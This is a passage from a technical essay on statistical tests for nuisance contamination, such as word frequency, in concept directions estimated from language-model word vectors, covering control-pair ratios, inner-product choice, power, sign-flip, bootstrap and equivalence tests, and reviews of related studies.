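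Because of the overlap, a non-zero score doesn't necessarily mean contamination. If the true gender direction and the frequency direction have a cosine of 0.2, even an uncontaminated gender direction gives control pairs with β = 1 a score of 0.2. Under an exact causal inner product, this cosine would be zero because gender and frequency are causally separable, but the estimated inner product is only approximately causal. The overlap still matters in practice, because anyone who uses projections onto the correct gender direction to measure gender will also partly measure frequency.

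Control pairs are meant to detect contamination by the nuisance they test. In an image-generation example from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), prompts about a young woman and an old man produced an age direction that also changed gender. Control pairs that change gender but keep age constant should have clearly non-zero scores on such a direction. Contamination can also be almost complete. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, success almost always coincided with the answer "contradiction" and failure with "entailment". A vector computed from the difference between successes and failures should therefore mostly capture the choice of label rather than the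 quality of the reasoning.

A correlated nuisance can produce a frequency score even if b̄_f is zero. For example, rare words tend to be longer. Suppose the directions for rarity and length have a cosine of 0.5, and length contaminates the gender direction with a coefficient of 0.4. Frequency controls with β = 1 then score 0.2/L, and the analyst may wrongly blame frequency. A nuisance can also distort a comparison between two concept directions. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) warns that some similarity between its steering vectors may partly reflect text length rather than a shared behaviour.

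These contributions can also cancel. With ā = 1, an overlap of −0.3 and a frequency coefficient of 0.3 add up to zero, although the estimated direction is about 17 degrees from the true one. If rarity and length had a cosine of 0.5, a length coefficient of −0.4 would cancel the contribution of a frequency coefficient of 0.2. When the control pairs have a frequency gap of the same sign as the target pairs, contamination by frequency can only raise the score, so a negative mean must come from the overlap, a correlated nuisance, an impurity in the control pairs or chance.

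A second gender direction, estimated from target pairs whose two words are equally frequent, can help separate overlap from contamination. The overlap between gender and frequency affects both directions, but only the original one contains the frequency gap. If the control score disappears for the matched direction, contamination probably caused it. If the score persists, overlap or a correlated nuisance is more likely. The comparison needs enough matched pairs, which a list of 11 pairs may not provide.

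### A worked example

Suppose that in whitened coordinates an analyst has estimated a male⇒female direction which, before scaling to length one, is

v = 1.0w + 0.4f + 0.3u

Here w is the true gender direction, f is frequency and u is an unmeasured nuisance. These three are perpendicular unit vectors, and the example ignores sampling noise. The vector m is the direction of a noun ending such as "-let", which does not contaminate v. The length of v is √(1 + 0.16 + 0.09) ≈ 1.118, so each cosine is the corresponding coefficient divided by 1.118.

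| Component | Coefficient | Cosine with v | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, w | 1.0 | 0.894 | 80.0% |
| Frequency, f | 0.4 | 0.358 | 12.8% |
| Unmeasured nuisance, u | 0.3 | 0.268 | 7.2% |
| Noun ending, m | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The contaminated direction is about 27 degrees from the true direction w. Held-out target pairs contain the same mixture and score 1.118 on average on the contaminated direction. They would score only 1.0 on w, so the contaminated direction looks slightly better by this measure.

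Frequency controls with the same gap as the target pairs have an average difference vector of 0.4f. Their mean score is 0.4 × 0.358 ≈ 0.143, and R is 0.143/1.118 ≈ 0.128. This equals frequency's share of the squared length, as it does for matched controls whenever the components are perpendicular. If the controls' gap were three times as large, R would be 0.384 for the same direction, so a report of R should also state the frequency gaps in both lists.

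The noun-ending controls, such as "book" and "booklet", correctly score zero because v contains no m, but this doesn't show whether v contains u. Suitable pairs for u would reveal it, just as the frequency pairs reveal f. No such pairs are available, either because nobody has thought of u or because no pair can change it while gender stays fixed, as with the suffix "-ess". Balancing the target list for known nuisances doesn't guarantee that u is absent either, because Xenos and colleagues note that implicit imbalances can remain after explicit balancing. Removing f completely would still leave 0.3u in the direction.

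An unmeasured nuisance may alter the score of a control built for something else. If u and f had a cosine of 0.3 instead of zero, the cosine between v and f would rise from 0.358 to 0.426. The analyst would see a larger frequency score but could not tell from the score alone that part of it came from u.

### How the inner product changes the score

The same pairs can give very different ratios under different inner products. Suppose that w, f and u are still perpendicular in the model's original coordinates, but the output vectors have twice the standard deviation along f that they have along w and u. Undoing the whitening doubles the frequency component, so v becomes proportional to 1.0w + 0.8f + 0.3u, and the ratio for matched frequency controls is 0.64/1.73 ≈ 0.37. If the output vectors instead had half the standard deviation along f, the ratio would be 0.04/1.13 ≈ 0.035. With the same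 word lists and model, changing the inner product therefore changes frequency's apparent share of the direction from 13 percent to 37 percent in the first case and to 4 percent in the second.

This concern applies to real models. Acharya and colleagues ranked the directions of the unembedding covariance matrix from highest variance to lowest, then measured how far down the ranking they had to go to cover half of a concept vector's squared length. For concept vectors from the final layer's activations, the directions needed held 93 percent of the total variance on average across 17 models, compared with 76 percent for random vectors. These concepts therefore lie mostly in low-variance directions, although one model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed almost no difference from random vectors. Differences between output vectors were instead concentrated in high-variance directions.

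Acharya and colleagues also cite earlier work that often links the few dimensions with unusually large variance to token frequency. If frequency occupies high-variance directions and a concept occupies low-variance ones, whitening lowers R, perhaps by a lot. A low ratio after whitening may therefore mean only that whitening has shrunk the frequency component. Analysts should choose the inner product before seeing the scores, and reporting the ratio under the ordinary inner product as well would be sensible.

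For output vectors, the causal inner product is still worth using because it relates the score to the model's predictions. Park and colleagues convert a word direction v into a steering vector by multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. By the softmax formula, adding t times this vector to the context vector changes the log-odds between the two words of a control pair by exactly t⟨v, cⱼ⟩. If "duke" is the rarer word and the pair king/duke has a positive score, steering the model towards female words also makes "duke" more likely relative to "king", whether the score comes from contamination or from overlap.

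In the follow-up paper on categories, adding a unit vector for plant⇒animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. Pairs of a mammal and a reptile can serve as controls because both words are animals, and their log-odds changed by only −0.06 on average. This average doesn't show that the direction is clean, because one would expect an average near zero even from a direction chosen at random. The changes for individual mammal and reptile pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2, close to the √2 ≈ 1.4 that differences between random words have along any direction after whitening.

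The choice of inner product is less settled for context vectors. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues argue that a flat geometry cannot capture how these vectors encode meaning. They compare two context vectors by how much the resulting predictions differ, and the same step can change predictions a lot in one part of the space and little in another. When they added a probe vector in Gemma-3-4B to try to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains", much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to" along the way. If they are right, a control score computed with one fixed inner product is only an approximation for these vectors.

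### Near-perpendicularity by default

Whitening also creates a more general problem, because it may bring scores near zero whatever the concepts are. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes almost all concepts look nearly perpendicular, including meaningless ones. It mainly criticizes the category paper, which presented perpendicular vectors in Gemma-2B as evidence that the model encodes hierarchies such as animal and mammal.

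Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on five nonsense categories that should not show this structure. Each contained roughly 100 unrelated words, and one included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the team expected opposites to have negative values. Random, untrained output vectors also produced the same geometry.

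Golechha and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Any invented hierarchy would then fit the theory, which they illustrate by sorting the letters a to f into "bleggs" and "rubes". Real models have many more words than dimensions, but random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are still almost perpendicular. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is about 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.016 for LLaMA-2. They conclude that near-perpendicularity counts as evidence only if the vectors are clearly closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be.

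Kiho Park, first author of the criticised papers, replied on LessWrong to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. He also said that the critics' plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from their word lists, the cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. According to a comment by the critics under the same post, Park and colleagues argue that the two need not be negatively related, even though they are opposites, because some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics remained concerned about what this would mean for steering.

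The new baselines address part of the criticism. When Park and colleagues replaced the parent category with a random one, the vectors were no longer perpendicular, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the result. Shuffling the word vectors initially preserved perpendicularity, because every word in "mammal" was also in "animal" and this nesting is enough to produce it. Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70 percent of words. The real vectors stayed perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had a cosine of about −0.2. This is decent evidence that the hierarchy result reflects meaning, but it does not show that every near-zero cosine in a whitened space does.

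Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, take a position between the two. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear together in text, and Nava and Wyart prove that, under mild conditions, this is enough for simple word embeddings to separate broad categories first and finer ones later. They find the same pattern in Gemma-2B's output vectors. On their account, the geometry is real, but concepts are only approximately perpendicular, as a by-product of word statistics. For the control score, this means one cannot assume that the overlap ⟨w, f⟩ is zero.

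The critique makes a near-zero cosine between a gender direction and a frequency direction much less reassuring. Suppose the analyst in the worked example has 11 target pairs and 20 control pairs from LLaMA-2. Suppose also that the shared part of the target differences has length 10, and that each pair's idiosyncratic part is as large as the difference between two random words, which is probably pessimistic. The expected cosine between the two averages is then only about 0.021, barely more than the 0.016 typical of random vectors, even though frequency makes up 12.8 percent of the shared part.

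Noise distorts the ratio R less. Noise in v shrinks the projections of control pairs and held-out target pairs by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Noise in the control pairs averages out instead of increasing a denominator. The expected ratio is still about 0.128, though a ratio from so few pairs would be imprecise. Held-out target pairs also reveal the extreme case that Golechha and colleagues describe, in which whitening makes all word vectors exactly perpendicular. Every control pair made of new words would then score zero, but so would every held-out target pair, and the ratio would be undefined.

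A clearly positive t̄ shows that v has captured something that new target pairs share, but it does not show that the control pairs share a direction. To check whether they do, the analyst can average half of the control pairs and project the other half onto that average. If the projection is near zero, the control pairs show no consistent frequency direction, and a low score on the gender direction is uninformative.

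### Correlating projections with nuisance changes

Sood's proposed correlation check for the target pairs can supplement the control score. Sood treats a strong correlation between projections and changes in length, sentiment or topic as "nuisance leakage", a sign that the direction partly encodes the nuisance.

In the linear model, a target pair's projection rises by ⟨v, f⟩ for each unit of its frequency gap, with all else equal. Control pairs with β = 1 estimate the same quantity, so the slope of the target pairs' projections against their frequency gaps is comparable to a control score. Both contain the same mixture of overlap, contamination and correlated nuisances.

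The correlation is harder to interpret because it also depends on how much the gaps vary. In the worked example, suppose the strength of the gender change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, and frequency is the only other thing that varies. The correlation is about 0.26 if the frequency gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 0.62 if they have a standard deviation of 0.6, even though the direction is equally contaminated in both cases. Reporting the slope avoids this problem, but neither the slope nor the correlation can be computed when every pair has the same gap.

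The target pairs can also mislead because several things change in them at once. If pairs with a stronger gender difference also have larger frequency gaps, projections and gaps will be correlated even when v has no frequency component. Control pairs avoid this by holding gender fixed. The correlation check, however, uses the words that built the direction, so it does not assume that "king" and "duke" differ in frequency in the same way as "actor" and "actress". It is worth using both methods because they fail in different circumstances. As with t̄, each target pair's projection should be computed on a direction estimated without that pair.

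Sood makes the check part of a broader assessment, which also tests whether a few dimensions explain most of the differences, whether different halves of the pairs give similar results, and whether projections follow independent ratings of the concept. A further check compares the subspaces of different concepts. The outcome is a "clean subspace", a "noisy subspace" or "no subspace", and in the last case the analyst should not claim to have isolated the concept. The option to reject a direction is useful, but the categories have a gap. A clean subspace requires low entanglement with nuisances, while rejection depends only on the other criteria. A stable direction that follows the ratings well but also encodes frequency therefore fits none of the three categories, and a systematically contaminated word list would produce just such a direction. Sood does not set numerical thresholds or test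 the scheme on a model.

### Possible readings

The table applies to frequency controls whose gaps match those of the target pairs in size and sign. Whether a ratio is "clearly" positive or negative depends on both its size and its uncertainty.

| Ratio R | Other evidence | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | R falls to about zero for a direction built from target pairs of equal frequency | Frequency contaminates the original direction |
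| Clearly positive | R stays about the same for that direction | Gender and frequency overlap under this inner product, a correlated nuisance contaminates both directions, or the control pairs change gender |
| Clearly positive | Only one kind of control pair, such as synonyms, has a high score | A side effect of that kind of pair, such as greater intensity |
| Close to 1 | Dictionaries and raters confirm that the control pairs leave gender unchanged | The direction mostly represents frequency or something closely correlated with it |
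| Clearly negative | The frequency gaps have been checked | Negative overlap, a correlated nuisance or impure control pairs, but not contamination by frequency alone |
| Near zero | Held-out target pairs score well, and the control pairs share a direction | Little contamination by frequency, unless several contributions cancel; other nuisances remain possible |
| Near zero | Projections of the target pairs rise steeply with their frequency gaps | Larger gaps accompany stronger gender differences, or the control pairs do not reproduce the frequency change in the target pairs |
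| Near zero | The control pairs do not share a direction | Uninformative |
| Unstable or undefined | Held-out target pairs also score near zero | The estimated direction does not capture the concept, so the test cannot begin |

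## How much contamination the test can detect

A ratio near zero is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected contamination large enough to matter. The chance of detecting it depends on the number of control pairs, how much their scores vary and, less obviously, the number of target pairs.

### The smallest detectable score

Suppose that m independent control pairs have scores with standard deviation σ. Their mean then has a standard error of σ/√m. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects zero when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. If the true mean is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed mean passes that threshold only half the time. For it to pass 80 percent of the time (a power of 80 percent), the true mean must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, so

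smallest detectable mean ≈ 2.8σ / √m

| Control pairs, m | Smallest detectable mean |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.40σ |
| 11 | 0.84σ |
| 32 | 0.50σ |
| 63 | 0.35σ |

The formula treats σ as known. An analyst who estimates σ from four scores needs a t-test, which raises the first figure to about 2.1σ. With 32 pairs the difference is negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which compares successive versions of language models that grade research proposals, reports the smallest effect detectable at 80 percent power alongside its negative results. Control scores need the same figure, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a negative result means that the direction is clean or that there were too few pairs to detect contamination.

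In the earlier LLaMA-2 example, with 11 target pairs and 20 control pairs, the test would find the contamination less than 30 percent of the time. The example's noise assumption, which is probably pessimistic, gives σ ≈ 1.4 after whitening. With frequency at 12.8 percent of the shared part, the expected mean control score is about 0.44, while the smallest detectable mean with 20 pairs is 0.89. Finding the contamination 80 percent of the time would take about 81 control pairs.

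More target pairs also help, because they make the direction less noisy, which raises the mean control score without widening the scatter around it. With 63 target pairs instead of 11, the expected mean score rises to about 0.84, and about 22 control pairs are enough.

### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test assumes that, without contamination, a control pair is as likely to score +x as −x. It doesn't require an estimate of σ or normally distributed scores.

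1. Compute the mean control score.
2. Flip the signs of the scores in every possible combination, of which there are 2^m, and compute the mean each time.
3. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The observed combination and its mirror image always count, so the smallest possible p-value with m pairs is 2/2^m. This is 0.125 with four pairs, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. Fewer than six pairs therefore can't reach the 5 percent level, however large their scores. With six, one small score of the opposite sign can be enough to miss it. If the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, four of the 64 combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one, and p is 0.0625.

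For longer lists, a random sample of combinations is enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses every combination when at most 18 differences are nonzero, and 100,000 random ones otherwise. The symmetry assumption is worth checking against the individual scores. If a few pairs have large positive side effects and the rest have small negative ones, the mean could be zero while the distribution is lopsided, and the p-value from a short list would be unreliable.

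Testing several nuisances raises the required number of pairs. Under Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, the smallest of k p-values must be below 0.05/k. Testing five nuisances therefore requires at least eight control pairs for each, and testing one nuisance on all 27 of Park and colleagues' concepts requires 11 pairs. This limit is easy to overlook. Jung and colleagues found that one of their own secondary analyses, with 1,300 tests and 10,000 random resamples per test, could not have produced a significant result, because its smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001 and the first threshold was about 0.00004. They therefore do not treat its lack of significant results as evidence of no effect.

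### Choosing a baseline

An analyst can compare the mean control score with several baselines, including sign flips, and each baseline suits a different question.

| Baseline | What varies | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The direction | Do the control pairs project onto v more than onto an arbitrary direction? |
| Random word pairs | The words | Do the control pairs move along v more than arbitrary words do? |
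| Sign-flipped controls | The order of the words within control pairs | Do the control pairs move along v consistently in one direction? |

In the example, the average control difference has a length of about 20.5. In LLaMA-2, its cosines with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so its projections onto those directions have a standard deviation of 0.32. This equals the standard error of the mean control score because whitening gives the words the same variance in every direction. Without whitening, words may vary much more along v than along a typical direction. The random-direction baseline would then be too narrow, and ordinary variation between words could look like contamination.

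Random word pairs have the opposite weakness because they change gender along with everything else, so their scores scatter more widely than those of well-made controls. They are useful for showing what counts as a large score in a given model. Sign flips keep both the direction and the words, so they are the best default for testing whether the mean differs from zero.

Whatever the baseline, one random draw is not enough. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open-weight model, to change how often it wrote events that alter relationships between characters. As a control, they steered it along a single random direction perpendicular to the intended one. The random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest steering strength and by 7.8 points at the highest. The intended direction had much larger effects, but we can't tell from one draw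 whether the control was typical.

Studies with more draws are more informative. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 directions for each of three kinds of control and found mean effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real steering vectors. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions and reported the variation between them. In one condition the standardized effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06. Control scores need no text generation, so scoring thousands of random directions takes almost no compute.

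Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* that the same vector can pass a test against one baseline and fail against another. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the vector. They also built 320 directions by randomly flipping the signs of the original pairs before averaging. Four of these had a larger effect than the vector, so it failed the preset 1 percent threshold.

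The flipped directions were hard to beat because many still resembled the original. Their cosines with the original had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions, and all four that exceeded the original's effect had cosines above 0.8. Flipping the target pairs to test for contamination has the same drawback. A flipped gender direction may keep much of both the gender and frequency components, sometimes with both signs reversed. Flipping the control scores avoids this problem because it does not change v.

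### Pairs that share words or languages

All these calculations assume that the control pairs are independent. Suppose an analyst pairs "king" with 20 rarer masculine nouns, and each word's projection onto v has an idiosyncratic part with standard deviation τ. The part from "king" is the same in all 20 scores, so it doesn't add to their spread. The usual formula gives a standard error of τ/√20 ≈ 0.22τ, but the true uncertainty is about 1.02τ, more than four times as large, and adding more partners for "king" can't bring it below τ. A sign-flip test fails in the same way, because one unusual word shifts every score in the same direction.

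Pairing the words in every possible way doesn't help either. Six common nouns and six rare ones can form 36 pairs, but the mean difference is the same as for six pairs that use each noun once. The single-token rule makes it more tempting to reuse words this way because it leaves fewer to choose from.

The same problem arises with languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) estimated a direction for grammatical agreement in each of 17 languages and added it to a multilingual model while the model read another language, which gave 272 ordered pairs. After Rahbar subtracted the effect of random directions, steering seemed to work less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.22. Treating the pairs as independent gives a p-value of 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 pairs, so they are not independent. When Rahbar shuffled the labels of the 17 languages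 instead of the pairs, the p-value was 0.155.

Correct counting does not remove every effect. In the same study, a classifier trained on one language did worse on more distant ones, with a correlation of −0.66, and this result remained significant when the languages were shuffled (p = 0.0001). Rahbar still doubts the size of the effect because the classifiers were no better than chance in four languages.

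For language controls, 46 English-French pairs may therefore be 46 observations about English and French but only one about languages in general. An analyst who wants to generalise across languages needs several of them and should count languages rather than pairs. Similar rules apply to texts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats all outputs from one prompt as a single unit, and Klein resamples whole families of restaurant reviews.

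### Resampling target and control pairs together

Testing the control scores on a fixed v ignores that other target pairs would have produced a different v. This is reasonable if the question is only about that vector. If the question is about the method, such as whether lists of this kind yield a contaminated gender direction, the uncertainty has to include variation in both the target and control lists. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the available data, can estimate this uncertainty.

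1. Group pairs that share a word into clusters.
2. Draw clusters with replacement from the target list until the sample is about as large as the original. Do the same with the control list.
3. Compute v from the drawn target pairs.
4. Average the scores of the drawn control pairs to get s̄, and the projections of the target pairs left out of the draw to get t̄. Record R = s̄/t̄.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval.

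Step 4 uses the target pairs left out of each draw as the held-out pairs, since the draw contains duplicates. With 11 unrelated target pairs, each draw leaves out about four. Some draws may have a t̄ near zero, which makes the ratio very large in magnitude. Nadaf's rule is to report a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero.

If each target pair has its own control, matched for its frequency gap, the analyst should resample the two together as a block. Otherwise a draw could combine target pairs with large gaps and controls with small ones. Jung and colleagues likewise resample whole blocks, each made up of the four stories that share a random seed.

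### Showing that contamination is small

Suppose the 20 control pairs in the example have a mean score of 0.2. With a standard error of 0.32, this is far from significant. If t̄ is 3.4, R is 0.06 and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.24, even ignoring the uncertainty in t̄. The interval includes zero, but also the true value of 0.128 and values nearly twice as large. Shi and colleagues interpret epidemiological controls the same way. If a control shows no association, there is no empirical evidence of bias, which is weaker than evidence that bias is absent.

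An equivalence test treats a direction as contaminated unless the data show otherwise. The analyst chooses a tolerance Δ, then tests whether the data rule out both a ratio above +Δ and a ratio below −Δ. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains that two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level are equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. An imprecise study fails this test, whereas imprecision in an ordinary test makes a direction look clean.

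The tolerance should depend on how much contamination is acceptable for the intended use. In the simple case where R is frequency's share of the direction's squared length, a tolerance of 0.05 allows frequency alone to turn the direction by about 13 degrees. An analyst who wants to steer a model could instead limit how much steering may change the odds between common and rare words.

Passing such a test takes many pairs. A direction whose true score is zero has at least an 80 percent chance of passing only if the tolerance for the mean score is at least 2.9σ/√m. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 for R would require about 580 control pairs if there are 11 target pairs, and about 160 if there are 63. Under these pessimistic assumptions about noise, a short word list is enough to detect severe contamination but not to show that a direction is clean.

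*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) argues that the tolerance can be set after the data are collected, as long as it is completely independent of them. Setting it in advance is the simplest way to show that independence. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring concepts in language models, reports that its thresholds and smallest detectable effect were recorded in a file before the main comparison began.

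The analyst can also report the smallest tolerance at which the direction would have passed, which *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (2019) calls the B-value. In the example it is about 0.21, the endpoint of the 90 percent interval that is farther from zero. Readers can compare it with their own tolerance. But the analyst can't adopt 0.21 as the tolerance afterwards and claim that the direction passed, because every data set passes at its own B-value.

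*Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) recommends running an ordinary test, then an equivalence test only if the first result is not significant, with "inconclusive" as a possible outcome. For contamination, it makes more sense to run both tests every time, because a ratio can differ from zero and still be harmless. The intervals below are invented and use a tolerance of 0.05.

| 90 percent interval for R | Reading |
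|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.18 | Positive and above the tolerance |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Positive but within the tolerance |
| −0.03 to 0.04 | Within the tolerance, with no detectable effect |
| −0.12 to 0.24 | Inconclusive |

Nadaf's study has a result like the second row, but without an interval. Before measuring, Nadaf set a limit of 0.30 on the overlap between a set of directions for a model's persona and a set for its writing style. The overlap was 0.182, which is below the limit but more than 100 times what random directions would give. Nadaf concludes that the persona directions are distinct from style but have a stylistic component.

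### Calibration with a planted nuisance

The formulas rest on simplifying assumptions, so the whole procedure is worth checking on contamination of known size. Xenos and colleagues planted one large topic imbalance to show its effect on steering. For calibration, the analyst instead plants a nuisance in graded amounts.

1. Estimate a frequency direction from control pairs reserved for this purpose, and scale it to length one.
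2. Subtract the existing average frequency component from the target differences, so that the starting point is approximately clean.
3. Add a chosen amount of the frequency direction to every target difference.
4. Resample both lists, estimate v again and run the test on the other control pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times for each amount, including zero, and record how often the test detects contamination.

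The test's detection limit is the smallest amount of planted contamination that it finds in 80 percent of runs. When nothing is planted, the test should report contamination in about 5 percent of runs. A much higher rate suggests that the pairs are dependent or that step 2 did not remove all the existing contamination. In the running example, the limit would be a frequency coefficient of about 0.8 relative to a gender coefficient of 1, which is twice the contamination actually present.

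Planting the nuisance by adding a vector gives an optimistic estimate of what the test can detect, because every pair receives exactly the same nuisance. If there are enough spare words, the analyst can instead replace some target pairs with others whose feminine word is rarer, which plants the nuisance as it would occur in practice.

Luo and colleagues used a similar procedure for steering. They built directions whose cosine with the most effective direction for changing the model's behaviour ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. Detection required at least three of four versions to beat the 95th percentile of all three baselines, and only the directions with a cosine of 0.20 met this criterion. Those with a cosine of 0.15 went undetected, and the real steering vector's cosine was only slightly higher, at 0.154. Against random directions alone, detection began between 0.05 and 0.07, even with a stricter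 threshold, so the choice of baseline changed the detection limit by about a factor of three. Their protocol requires such a calibration before anyone draws a negative conclusion.

### Effects that cancel in the mean

All the tests so far concern the mean, which can be zero even when frequency clearly affects individual words. Suppose that rarer titles of nobility shift towards the feminine end of v and rarer occupations shift equally far towards the masculine end. A balanced control list would have a mean score of zero. The direction would have no overall tilt towards rare words, but it could still give a misleading gender score for a particular word.

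Klein found such cancellation in restaurant reviews, using linear scores for service sentiment trained on data in which opinions of food and service were uncorrelated. Reversing the opinion of the food shifted a typical score from Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 7 percent of the gap between positive and negative service reviews. Ignoring the direction of each shift, the average was 25 percent. Placebo edits moved the score by 6 percent, but they changed less of the text than the food edits did, so harmless edits as large as the food edits might move the score more.

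Random variation alone gives an average absolute score of about 0.8σ for normally distributed scores, so the analyst has to compare the average absolute score, or the standard deviation, with that of placebo pairs. This comparison is much less sensitive than a test of the mean. If frequency shifts half the pairs by +0.5σ and half by −0.5σ, the standard deviation rises by only 12 percent. Detecting this with 80 percent power takes roughly 630 control pairs and as many placebo pairs. If all the shifts have the same sign, a test of the mean with 32 control pairs is enough.

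Separate means for plausible subgroups are more sensitive, if the analyst chooses the groups before seeing the scores. For example, Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Gemma on a pool of proposals and found that the newer version was stricter by 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. When they divided the proposals into three groups by quality, the difference changed sign between groups.

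## What fixed-concept tests have found

Researchers have rarely run the control-pair test described above. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested a concept direction with word pairs differing only in frequency, word form or language. Two studies came close but used whole prompts instead of words. Several others fixed or removed the target in other ways and looked for a remaining signal. None reports a ratio like R, so the amounts of contamination they found are hard to compare.

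### Frequency in shuffled corpora

The clearest evidence on frequency comes from static word embeddings, which predate today's language models. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in a body of text, and social scientists use these vectors to measure stereotypes. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, examined a common gender score, which is a word's average cosine similarity with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average similarity with eight male words.

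This score is a projection onto a concept direction. If every vector is first scaled to length one, a word's average cosine with a set of words equals its dot product with the set's mean vector, so

score(x) = xᵀ(mean of the female vectors − mean of the male vectors)

The difference between two words' scores is therefore the pair's control score, except that the direction has not been scaled to length one.

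In embeddings trained on English Wikipedia, frequent words leaned male. This could reflect the text itself, since frequent words might occur more often in passages about men. To test this, the researchers made five random shuffles of the corpus, which has roughly 1.7 billion words, and trained new embeddings on each. Shuffling preserves how often a word occurs but destroys its context, so no word can have a real association with either gender. In both GloVe and word2vec embeddings, the scores still became more male as frequency rose, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female under GloVe and slightly male under word2vec. A score calculated directly from word co-occurrence counts, without embeddings, leaned slightly male at all frequencies but showed no clear dependence on frequency.

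Valentini and colleagues suggest that the embeddings pick up a difference in frequency between the male and female words. Calculated from their published counts, this gap averages −0.49 in base-10 logarithms, so the male words are typically about three times as common. About four fifths of the gap comes from "his" (9.6 million occurrences) and "hers" (5,706), so a single unbalanced pair can account for most of the imbalance in a short list.

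Shuffling the corpus leaves the words with no meaning, so a slight shift in gender cannot explain the result. The experiment therefore avoids the main weakness of control pairs. But it doesn't measure how strongly frequency contaminates a direction estimated from ordinary text. The effect may be unusually large in a shuffled corpus, where embeddings can capture little besides frequency.

In a companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tested the effect in ordinary text. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000, while the count for "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion should leave the typical contexts of "he" unchanged, so in the linear model it changes only the frequency gap b̄. They scored several thousand words by their cosine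 with "she" minus their cosine with "he".

Under FastText, a third embedding method, all words scored as female once "he" was rare enough. Under GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Results were similar for African versus European and for rich versus poor. In the same paper's repeats of the shuffling experiment, similarity between words depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings. So for static embeddings, a frequency gap in the target words is enough to distort a concept score.

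Repeating the shuffling experiment on a language model would require training one from scratch on scrambled text, and the search found no one who had done so. The available evidence is correlational. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that frequency influences the geometry of language models' word vectors throughout training, but its design cannot separate frequency from some of the other factors it examines. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studies nouns for inanimate objects and lists the unstable vectors of rare words as one source of what it calls semantic contamination, along with ambiguous words and cultural associations that make an object seem masculine or feminine. Contamination by frequency is therefore plausible in language models, but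 its size is unknown.

### A label preference mistaken for reasoning

Yuan and Vlachos tested for contamination by output labels in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, where success on contradiction items nearly always coincided with the answer "contradiction". Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, identified none of 4,957 contradictions in one test set. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. When they added their success-minus-failure vector on contradiction items only, accuracy on the benchmark rose to 100 percent, as if the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

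Yuan and Vlachos then applied the vector to 500 items of a kind the model already handled well, such as inferring from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and the model wrongly labeled 298 items as contradictions, up from 2. They call this check Cross-Rule Transfer. It follows the logic of a control pair, because the model needs no help reasoning about these items and a vector that improved only reasoning should not change its answers.

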